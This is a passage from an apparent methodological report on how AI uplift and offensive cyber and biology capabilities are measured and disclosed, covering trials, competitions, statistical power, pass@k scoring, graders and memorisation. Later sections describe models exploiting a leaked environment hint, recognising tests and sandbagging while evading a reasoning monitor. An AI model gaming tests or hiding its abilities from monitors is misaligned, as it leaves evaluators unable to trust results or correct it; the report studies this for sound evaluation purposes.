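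Both results are easy to misquote. Someone could cite the trial in late 2026 as proof that AI gives attackers no significant help, or cite the retest as proof that a beginner can break into a defended company for $20. To prevent this, each summary needs to include a few facts:

| | RAND's trial | RAND's retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | People advised by a chatbot | An AI agent with light supervision |
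| Models | Leading models from 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 |
| Comparison | Randomly assigned people without AI | Participants in the earlier trial |
| Supported claim | Chatbot access had no clear effect on completion | An agent could complete the same challenges quickly and cheaply |
| What remains untested | Later models and agents | Novices using the agent, and targets with defenders |

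The trial's results were already out of date for the newest models when RAND published them, a common problem with such slow studies. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they might do a few years after a model's release. Researchers can reduce the problem cheaply, as RAND did, by keeping the trial's tasks, running the newest agent on them just before publication, and reporting both results. But the control results will also become outdated as ordinary software and people's skills improve.

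### Two biology studies with opposite headlines

Hong and colleagues' trial, reported in February 2026, is unusually realistic. From June to August 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, using harmless materials for tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before randomisation, so that training would not differ between the arms. The AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

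The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users had a higher success rate on one core task, growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Among the people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues rightly kept to their plan of counting everyone in the main result, since comparing only the people who stayed can undo the benefit of randomisation.

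The AI arm also progressed further before getting stuck. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more AI users than control participants got that far. As in RAND's trial, AI seems to have helped more people get started than finish. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

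The other biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely on computers. Novices answered questions and wrote code on eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The main result was that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

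The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the change. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so AI users were roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large effect.

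The participants used models from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so better AI is unlikely to explain the different results. The difference between the tasks is a more plausible explanation. Someone answering a written question can copy a correct answer from the model, whereas someone in a laboratory has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when it is wrong. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to describe.

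The quality of the evidence differs too. In the computer-based study, ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks with or without AI.

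On one benchmark, people without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI gave no advantage because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants didn't need AI to find it. That explanation is uncertain, because an omission from the instructions and some model refusals also affected this benchmark. Still, the amount of help a trial gives its control arm can change the uplift.

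The study also shows that a model's own score is an unreliable guide to what its users can do. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using AI scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices using AI scored 27.8%. An evaluator who had tested only the models would have overestimated their users on LAB-Bench and underestimated them on Humanity's Last Exam.

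### When teams choose whether to use AI

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells cybersecurity training, held a contest called NeuroGrid with separate AI and human-only teams. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 AI teams with 958 human teams on 36 challenges. It reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall and 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

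The report calls this the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. The teams faced the same challenges, but they chose whether to enter with AI, so the comparison was not a randomised trial. People who can build or run an AI agent may already be better at hacking and more determined to win than the average entrant.

Selection of this kind can produce an apparent uplift even if AI doesn't help. Suppose strong teams solve 50% of the challenges and weak teams solve 10%, with or without AI. If 80% of the AI teams are strong but only 20% of the human teams are, the AI teams will solve 42% on average and the human teams 18%, an apparent 2.3-fold uplift.

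Data from the next year suggest that strong teams tend to choose AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Only 54 teams in the competition had registered agents. The article notes that this does not show the agents caused the high rankings.

Competition results are also hard to compare across years. The number of teams that solved everything rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, but Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that the number and mix of challenges had changed.

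It is unclear whether all the AI teams at NeuroGrid had the same kind of help. Hack The Box describes people working with AI, but *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the entrant who came fifth, describes an AI-only contest. 0ca solved nothing manually and only launched the agents, watched them and encouraged them to try again when they gave up. If some teams did this while others worked closely with their AI, the average result does not represent either approach.

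The 3.2 figure also depends on Hack The Box's method, which was to divide the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then average the ratios. This can give a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if AI teams beat human teams by 50% to 40% on an easy challenge and by 5% to 1% on a hard one, the ratios average about 3.1, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about a third higher. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

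The competition is useful evidence of what AI teams can achieve under time pressure, and it had far more participants than any of the trials. To measure uplift, the organisers could give AI access to some applicants by lottery and compare them with those who didn't get it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests something similar for product launches, because companies often can't give everyone access at once anyway.

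*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes another competition, a 24-hour university contest in which participants used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations, while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. This comparison shows what people add to the AI, but the contest had no randomly chosen group working without AI, which would also have shown how much the AI helped people.

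### What a null result can rule out

Researchers often report "no significant uplift" when a trial was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

RAND's 157 participants make about 78 per arm. Suppose 20% of the control arm succeeds. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest gain that a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting is

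smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 78] ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. The 0.40 is the success rate with AI after a gain of 20 points. The table shows how quickly smaller gains become hard to detect.

| True gain over a 20% control rate | Chance of detecting it with 78 per arm | People needed per arm for an 80% chance |
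|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | about 1,090 |
| 10 points | 31% | about 290 |
| 20 points | 80% | about 78 |
| 30 points | over 95% | about 36 |

A gain of 10 points would increase the number of successful attackers by half, but a trial of this size would miss it more than two-thirds of the time. Splitting participants by skill makes gains even harder to detect. If RAND's two tiers had been equal in size, each would have had about 39 people per arm, and the smallest reliably detectable gain would have been about 29 points. On those assumptions, the 18-point gain for novices could be real and still not reach significance.

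Few trials are much larger. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Hong and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power with a one-sided test, assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

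They disclose this and give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two completion rates. The results are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters. The low rates limit the uplift in percentage points, but a doubling could still matter if many people were trying.

A report of a null result should therefore state the smallest effect the trial could reliably have found and the interval around the effect it found. STREAM's provisional advice on uplift studies is likewise that researchers should be clear about what their study had the power to show. For example, "We found no significant uplift" could become "We found no significant uplift, but had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point gain."

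To claim that a model provides no material uplift, the developer has to decide before the trial how large a gain would be material, and then show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies below that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points, and 20% of people succeed in each arm of a trial with 78 people per arm. The interval for the difference is about −13 to +13 points, so the trial would not rule out a material gain even though it found no difference between the arms.

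*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. This reduces false alarms, but detecting a 20-point gain would take about 133 people per arm instead of 78. The stricter level suits claims that AI has an effect. When a developer claims that a model is safe, however, the more dangerous mistake is missing a real effect, which the stricter level makes more likely unless the trial is also larger.

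*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It argues that these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour.

Detailed descriptions based on chat logs and step-by-step records are valuable because they can show why a trial found little uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, a problem that newer models might not have. But release is a yes-or-no decision, and several companies have promised to base it on whether uplift is "material". A description of a few participants can't show how often people succeed only because they had AI, so a developer that relies on one should not claim to have ruled out material uplift.

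## Which details of the AI system, its budget and the scoring must be disclosed?

RAND's retest changed both the models and the way of using them, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Tests of a model working alone have the same problem. The score depends on the model's version, safeguards and tools, the help it gets, its budget and the scoring rule, and changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion.

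### The exact version of the model and the test

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a company-network range, in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did about as well. It averaged a 71.4% pass rate on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

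But AISI had tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. It later received a newer one, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The sceptics were right about the version in the published tests, but the stronger version was the one that mattered, because the companies in Project Glasswing had it from the start, as Epoch AI points out.

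With ten attempts per version, the gap between three and six completions could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.37). The Cooling Tower result and Epoch AI's comparison across many benchmarks make it much more likely that the improvement is real. A model report should state the exact version tested, the dates of testing, and whether customers receive that version. Evertz and colleagues found that released models also vary between snapshots.

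Test suites also change between versions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Irregular's result for Sol as 34 of 226. The suite had grown, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), which is two and a half times Sol's rate in the system card and about four times its rate in Irregular's report.

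### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the model declined to answer many of them fully. The conclusion depends on how the evaluators count those refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60 (63%) |
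| Leave them out | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Count them as correct | 54 of 60 (90%) |

OpenAI's warning threshold, based on the answers experts most often gave, was 80%. Only the first method puts the model below it. OpenAI published the first and third percentages. The second can be calculated from them, using the method SecureBio applied in its own tests of Astra. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit on the score, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong.

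Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards for cyber tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch, notes that Astra's highest cyber scores come from a version of the model that customers cannot use. Such scores are the right evidence for a claim about what could happen if attackers stole the model or got round its safeguards, but they are little evidence of what ordinary customers could do with it.

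Safeguards can make a large difference to results. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the incident. Developers should therefore publish results with and without safeguards, and list the safeguards they switched off.

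### Scaffold and tools

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. An agent scaffold designed for the CyBench challenges exploited one of them (2.5%) within five attempts. Teams of agents with more suitable tools exploited up to about five (13%). The gap is only about four vulnerabilities, so its true size is uncertain, but an evaluator who had tried only the first scaffold would have reported almost no ability.

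One of the tools, sqlmap, is a conventional program that searches for database flaws automatically, so the AI might have contributed little to some of the successes. Evaluators should also report a baseline showing what the tools achieve without the model.

Nobody can try every scaffold before release. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because other scaffolds, longer runs or further training might bring out more capability. Users will try many of these after release, so a low score with one simple scaffold is weak evidence of safety.

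The scaffold also determines what counts as one attempt. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task at the same time. One such run may contain dozens of parallel searches, so it isn't comparable with a run by a single agent.

### Prompts and hints

The best-known result that depended on a hint comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024). The paper reported that an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 publicly known vulnerabilities (87%). The researchers had given the agent a published description of each flaw.

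When Fang and colleagues removed the vulnerability descriptions, the agent's success rate fell to 7%, or one vulnerability. The agent still identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but could exploit only one of them. Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, and they reported both success rates prominently. Anyone who repeated only the 87% left out the fact that the agent had been given the descriptions.

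The 87% figure is the share of vulnerabilities exploited in at least one of five attempts, while the average attempt succeeded 40% of the time. The agent could search the web, so readers need to know whether it found published exploits there. The researchers withheld the prompt from the public version of the paper for ethical reasons but offered it on request. They described its length and general content, including that it encouraged the agent to be creative and not give up.

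AI has improved quickly since then, but the published scores have not risen steadily. A year later, *CVE-Bench* reported 13%, far below the earlier 87%, although its agents also had descriptions of the vulnerabilities and five attempts. The two studies used different vulnerabilities, so the lower score doesn't mean that AI got worse.

OpenAI later used a harder form of *CVE-Bench*. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gave its models neither a description nor the source code and reported the average success of single attempts. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the benchmark because its models' scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Astra's browser and operating-system exploits also began without a description. The 7% result from 2024 is therefore no longer reassuring about what AI can do without a description.

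OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 environments. If a model solved half of the 34, its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%, depending on the missing six. A report should list the excluded tasks and explain why the evaluators left them out.

### Help from people

Evaluators sometimes help a model when it gets stuck. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in three phases. The model first worked by itself. Where it failed, the testers gave it more context, and finally a person worked with it interactively. This design is sensible because it can show how much help the model needs. But the published account gives only an overall conclusion, that the model did not cross Amazon's threshold, without a success rate for each phase.

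The same report describes a network-forensics challenge that the model solved only with manual guidance. If a table listed the challenge only as "solved", readers would think the model had done it alone.

OpenAI's account of its expert-led tests is clearer. OpenAI says that in the browser and operating-system tests, the experts supervised the model only to ensure safety and check its results, and could not give it ideas or steer its research.

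People did intervene once in the browser test. After 29 hours the model produced a working exploit, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Their request included no technical help, but the model could learn from it that the first exploit was not enough. The account gives enough detail for readers to judge this intervention, but it does not say how many runs the experts started, so readers can't work out a success rate.

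### Tokens, time and cost

Evaluators have to stop a run at some point, usually after a set number of tokens, steps or hours. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for its long-term comparison of models. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

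A fixed token limit can also understate progress. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI used the low limit to keep results comparable across years, and without it the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The low-limit figures are suitable for tracking models over time but not for estimating the most a model can do.

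How evaluators divide a token budget among runs also affects the result. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so one run of 100 million tokens might succeed where ten runs of 10 million would all fail.

More tokens do not always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents gain most from a larger budget where they can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit. Reports on cyber tests should therefore show how the score changes with the budget, or at least state whether it was still rising when the evaluators stopped.

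Budgets also determine what an attack costs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's preferred measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. An invented example shows why it can fall and then rise as the limit increases:

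| Token limit | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $4 | 10% | $40 |
| 50 million | $12 | 15% | $80 |

An attacker who can retry would choose the middle limit, because many of the longer runs only continue work that has already gone wrong, but an evaluator measuring the most the model can do needs the highest limit.

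Comparisons with human labour need more care. Fang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 cost $3.52 per attempt, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. They estimated $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours to reproduce each vulnerability in their benchmark, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same rate. Their figure covers different vulnerabilities and includes setting up the software, so it can't simply replace the half-hour, but it shows that the comparison depends far more on the assumed human time than on the price of tokens.

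### One attempt or sixteen?

Many scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts. Evaluators call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72% in 12 attempts and about 81% in 16. Two developers could therefore publish scores of 10% and 81% for equally capable models. The table applies the formula to the scoring rules of several tests, most of them from Epoch AI's review.

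| Test | Attempts counted | Score of a model with a 10% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTFs | 1 | 10% |
| OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench | 1 | 10% |
| The study by Fang and colleagues | 5 | 41% |
| Anthropic's test on cryptocurrency contracts | 8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's CTFs | 12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 16 | 81% |

OpenAI's scoring rule for its CTFs is ambiguous. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If it averaged over all possible sets of 12 runs, a challenge solved once in 16 runs would score 0.75. If it picked the best 12 runs, the same challenge would score 1, and the metric would be pass@16.

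Real results rarely follow the formula, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine. It succeeds in 10% of attempts, but its score after 16 attempts is still 10%.

noze reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four on OpenAI's SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to work out what a program does without its source code. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Evidently, it would keep failing most of the tasks it failed at first. Readers therefore need the results for each task to convert a single-attempt score into a 12-attempt score, or the reverse.

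Attempts can also affect one another. An agent may benefit from files that an earlier run left on the target, as happened in RAND's retest. Outside the laboratory, a failed attack may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Reports should therefore give both the single-attempt rate and the score after many attempts. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to claims about attackers who would get only one chance. The score after many attempts suits claims about attackers who can retry unnoticed, for example on their own copy of the software.

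Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results has a similar effect to allowing extra attempts. Krishna and colleagues report Nova 2.0 Lite's best result from three reasoning modes on several benchmarks, and they say so. Without that note, readers would take these figures for the model's normal performance.

### How the evaluators judged success

Fang and colleagues judged each exploit by hand. That works for 15 vulnerabilities, but large benchmarks need automated graders. The grader in *CVE-Bench* accepts any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected data or logging in as an administrator. This rule works well for testing whether an agent can compromise a website, but it doesn't show that the agent exploited a particular vulnerability, because the agent may have got in another way.

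ExploitGym's stricter rule counts only exploits of the intended vulnerability, and a second AI judges each case. An AI judge can make mistakes, so a report should disclose how often people checked its decisions and how often they disagreed with them.

Partial credit makes scores harder to interpret. ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the JavaScript engine used in the Chrome browser, has 16 stages of progress. OpenAI combines the stages reached in five attempts and gives full credit if any attempt runs the attacker's code. A score of 50% could mean the model completed half of the attacks, or got halfway through all of them and completed none. These results represent very different levels of danger, so the report should also give the share of attacks the model completed.

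Graders change as well. OpenAI scored its previous model with the public grader of SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, but then decided that this grader could not reliably identify the cause of a crash. For Astra, it added an AI agent that checks whether repairing the relevant file stops the attack. This is an improvement, but scores from the new grader aren't comparable with scores from the old one, so evaluators who change a grader should rescore the earlier runs.

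A negative control can expose a faulty grader, but it won't reveal that the model had already seen the answer.

### Answers the model had already seen

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI says the result may be inflated because the model's training data probably included old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given. It then recalled a different published vulnerability by its catalogue number and used it to complete the attack.

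OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Memorisation may explain only part of Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, and OpenAI describes these results as rates of complete attacks, whereas the original score gives partial credit.

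The new version of the test is better evidence of progress. On the old version, Astra reached the maximum score of 100%, while Sol scored 78.5%. On the new one, Astra's score was more than three times Sol's. Astra also used two previously unreported vulnerabilities during the new test, which it can't have memorised.

Evaluators should state both the model's training cut-off date and what the agent could reach online. In the study by Fang and colleagues, 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those 11. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for those nine, but an agent that can search the web could still have found help on a web page.

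### Cheating and recognising a test

The test environment can leak information about the answer. In one OpenAI test, the model had to choose which of five proteins would bind to a target, and was not told how many would. Some development versions of Astra inferred that there was only one, because the name of a setting in the environment contained "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, and has retired the test. The released model scored 0% on it, so the leak did not inflate the final result.

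Bengio and colleagues warn that such loopholes are a growing problem, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave more safely than it otherwise would, or deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging. When it told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors.

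Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it hid its abilities in its real tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was hiding its abilities. A low score therefore needs more supporting evidence than a high one. For example, evaluators can train the model on similar tasks and check whether its score jumps.

### Reading the transcripts

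Reading transcripts is still the best way to find many of these errors. In an apparent success, reviewers can see whether the model used a leaked answer or a human hint. In a failure, they can see whether the model lacked the skill, refused, ran out of tokens or faced a target that had crashed. Evaluators should read some failures too, because corrections from reviewing only successes can lower the score but not raise it.

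Long tests produce more text than people can read, so evaluators often use another AI to search it. The report should state how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and what they found. If reviewers read 30 of 300 successful runs, chosen at random, and find no cheating, up to about 10% of the successful runs could still involve cheating, at 95% confidence.

A report should disclose any parts of the record that outside evaluators lacked. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated attacks, so AISI could see what the model did but often not why. Finding no sign of cheating is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat if most of its reasoning was unavailable.

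Some mistakes will still get through. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, so anyone who cited the old figures can see that they were wrong.

### A sample disclosure

Suppose a developer announces that its Model Z "exploits 45% of new web vulnerabilities". The table shows what the developer should publish about the AI system, the budget and the scoring.

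| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | Model Z, version of 14 October 2026, highest reasoning setting; customers receive the same version |
| Safeguards | Off in the main test; on in a second test |
| Tasks | 40 vulnerabilities, all disclosed after the training data ended; none excluded |
| Scaffold and tools | One agent with a command line, a browser and a standard scanner; no internet access. The scanner alone exploited 2 of the 40 |
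| Prompt and hints | The goal and the website's address; no description or source code. Full prompt published |
| Human help | None after the start |
| Limit | 50 million tokens per attempt; the success rate was still rising at the limit |
| Attempts | 10 per vulnerability, 400 in total, with the target reset each time |
| Result per attempt | 84 of 400 (21%; 95% interval 12% to 30%, allowing for differences between tasks) |
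| Result within 10 attempts | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Result with safeguards on | 8 of 400 attempts (2%); 4 of 40 vulnerabilities at least once |
| Cost | $9 per attempt, or about $43 per success, excluding staff time |
| Scoring | The automated grader reported 96 successes. Two people read all 96 transcripts and rejected 12, in which the agent had found a password left in the test environment by mistake |
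| Review of failures | 50 of 304, chosen at random; in two of them the target had crashed |

The 45% in the announcement is accurate, but it applies to someone who has the model without its safeguards and can try ten times. For a customer using the public product, 4 of 40 is the better figure. A reader who knew only the 21% and assumed the attempts were independent would have expected the model to exploit about 90% of the vulnerabilities within ten attempts, twice as many as it did.

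## How many targets are needed, and which of their settings must be stated?

In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 72.4% of its runs. Almost every success used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two bugs from the test, the rate fell to 4.4%.

The 72.4% comes from 250 runs. Anthropic gave the model crashes in 50 categories, all found in Firefox 147 by an older model, and started five runs from each category. A run earned full marks if the model ran its own code and copied a secret file, and half marks for partial control of a crash. The model could switch to any crash in the set and was good at recognising the most promising ones, so the 50 starting points kept leading to the same two bugs.

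*Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's cyber results, transcribes the percentages from the company's charts:

| Share of runs | All bugs | Without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full success | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, full or partial success | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, full or partial success | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full or partial success | 4.4% | 12.0% |

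If the 250 runs were independent, the 95% interval around 72.4% would be about 67% to 78%. The rate without the two bugs is far outside that range because the interval accounts only for variation between runs against the same set of bugs.

An attacker needs only one way in, so the 72.4% is relevant wherever the software contains a bug as easy to exploit as those two. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview can exploit most bugs it is given. The 4.4% is better evidence on that question, though the model got partway in most of those runs. Neither rate applies to Firefox as people use it, because the test left out some of the browser's protections, including the process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the program.

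The two older models also swapped ranks when the two bugs were removed. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had wasted effort on these bugs, which it recognised as promising but couldn't exploit, and did better once it had to look elsewhere. As with the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs, a ranking of models on one or two targets may not hold for others.

Anthropic ran the second version of the test voluntarily, and without it nobody outside the company would have known how narrow the result was. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 245 full exploits in 250 runs (98.0%) on the original test, but no result without the two bugs, so readers can't tell whether the newer model can exploit more bugs or just exploits the same two more reliably.

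The same report includes a much broader test, with about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets, or about 2%. This task is harder because the model has to find a vulnerability by itself in fully patched software, so the number of targets explains only part of the difference from the 98% result. Still, readers would form very different impressions of the model depending on which of the two results they saw.

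### How much are 100 runs worth?

Runs against the same target tend to turn out alike because the model faces the same bug and obstacles each time. The within-target correlation measures how alike they are. It is 0 when runs on the same target are no more alike than runs on different targets, and 1 when every run on a given target has the same outcome. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust margins of error for such groups of related results. It also states that a group whose results are perfectly correlated counts as one observation.

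*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula for the cases in between:

effective number of runs = total runs / [1 + (runs per target − 1) × correlation]

Suppose evaluators attack 10 targets 10 times each, and the within-target correlation is 0.6:

effective number of runs = 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 100 / 6.4 ≈ 15.6

The evaluators learn about as much about other targets from the 100 runs as they would from one run against each of 16 targets. A correlation of 0.6 could arise if the model succeeded about 89% of the time against five of the targets and 11% of the time against the other five. Its overall success rate would be 50%, which is far from its rate against any of the ten targets.

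The table shows what happens if the evaluators add runs or targets, assuming the same correlation and an overall success rate of 50%.

| Targets | Runs per target | Total runs | Effective runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 15.6 | 25% to 75% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 16.6 | 26% to 74% |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 62.5 | 38% to 62% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 40% to 60% |

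Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 1,000 on the same ten targets hardly narrows the interval, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7. Spreading the original 100 runs over 50 targets narrows it far more.

These intervals are approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls the effective number of runs a first-order heuristic and prefers a model in which the success rate varies by target. With only ten targets, the true intervals would be somewhat wider, because ten are too few to measure that variation well. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of runs to 29% of the nominal number when each target has 25 runs.

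Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced 222 full exploits in 410 runs (54%) on ExploitBench, with ten runs on each of 41 bugs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 49% to 59%. If runs on the same bug had a correlation of 0.6, the 410 runs would give only as much information as about 64 independent runs, and the interval would be 42% to 66%. All 41 bugs are in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, so even the wider interval applies only to V8.

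Evaluators may understandably reuse targets, because rerunning an AI agent may cost a few dollars, whereas building a new target can take hours of expert work, as it did for CVE-Bench. Repeated runs are also the only way to learn how reliably an agent succeeds against a particular target. If an agent attacks each target once and succeeds on half of them, evaluators can't tell whether it has an even chance against every target or always succeeds against some and always fails against the rest.

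### How many targets are enough?

The number of targets needed depends on the claim. One target is enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of system at all, if the evaluators confirm that the success was real.

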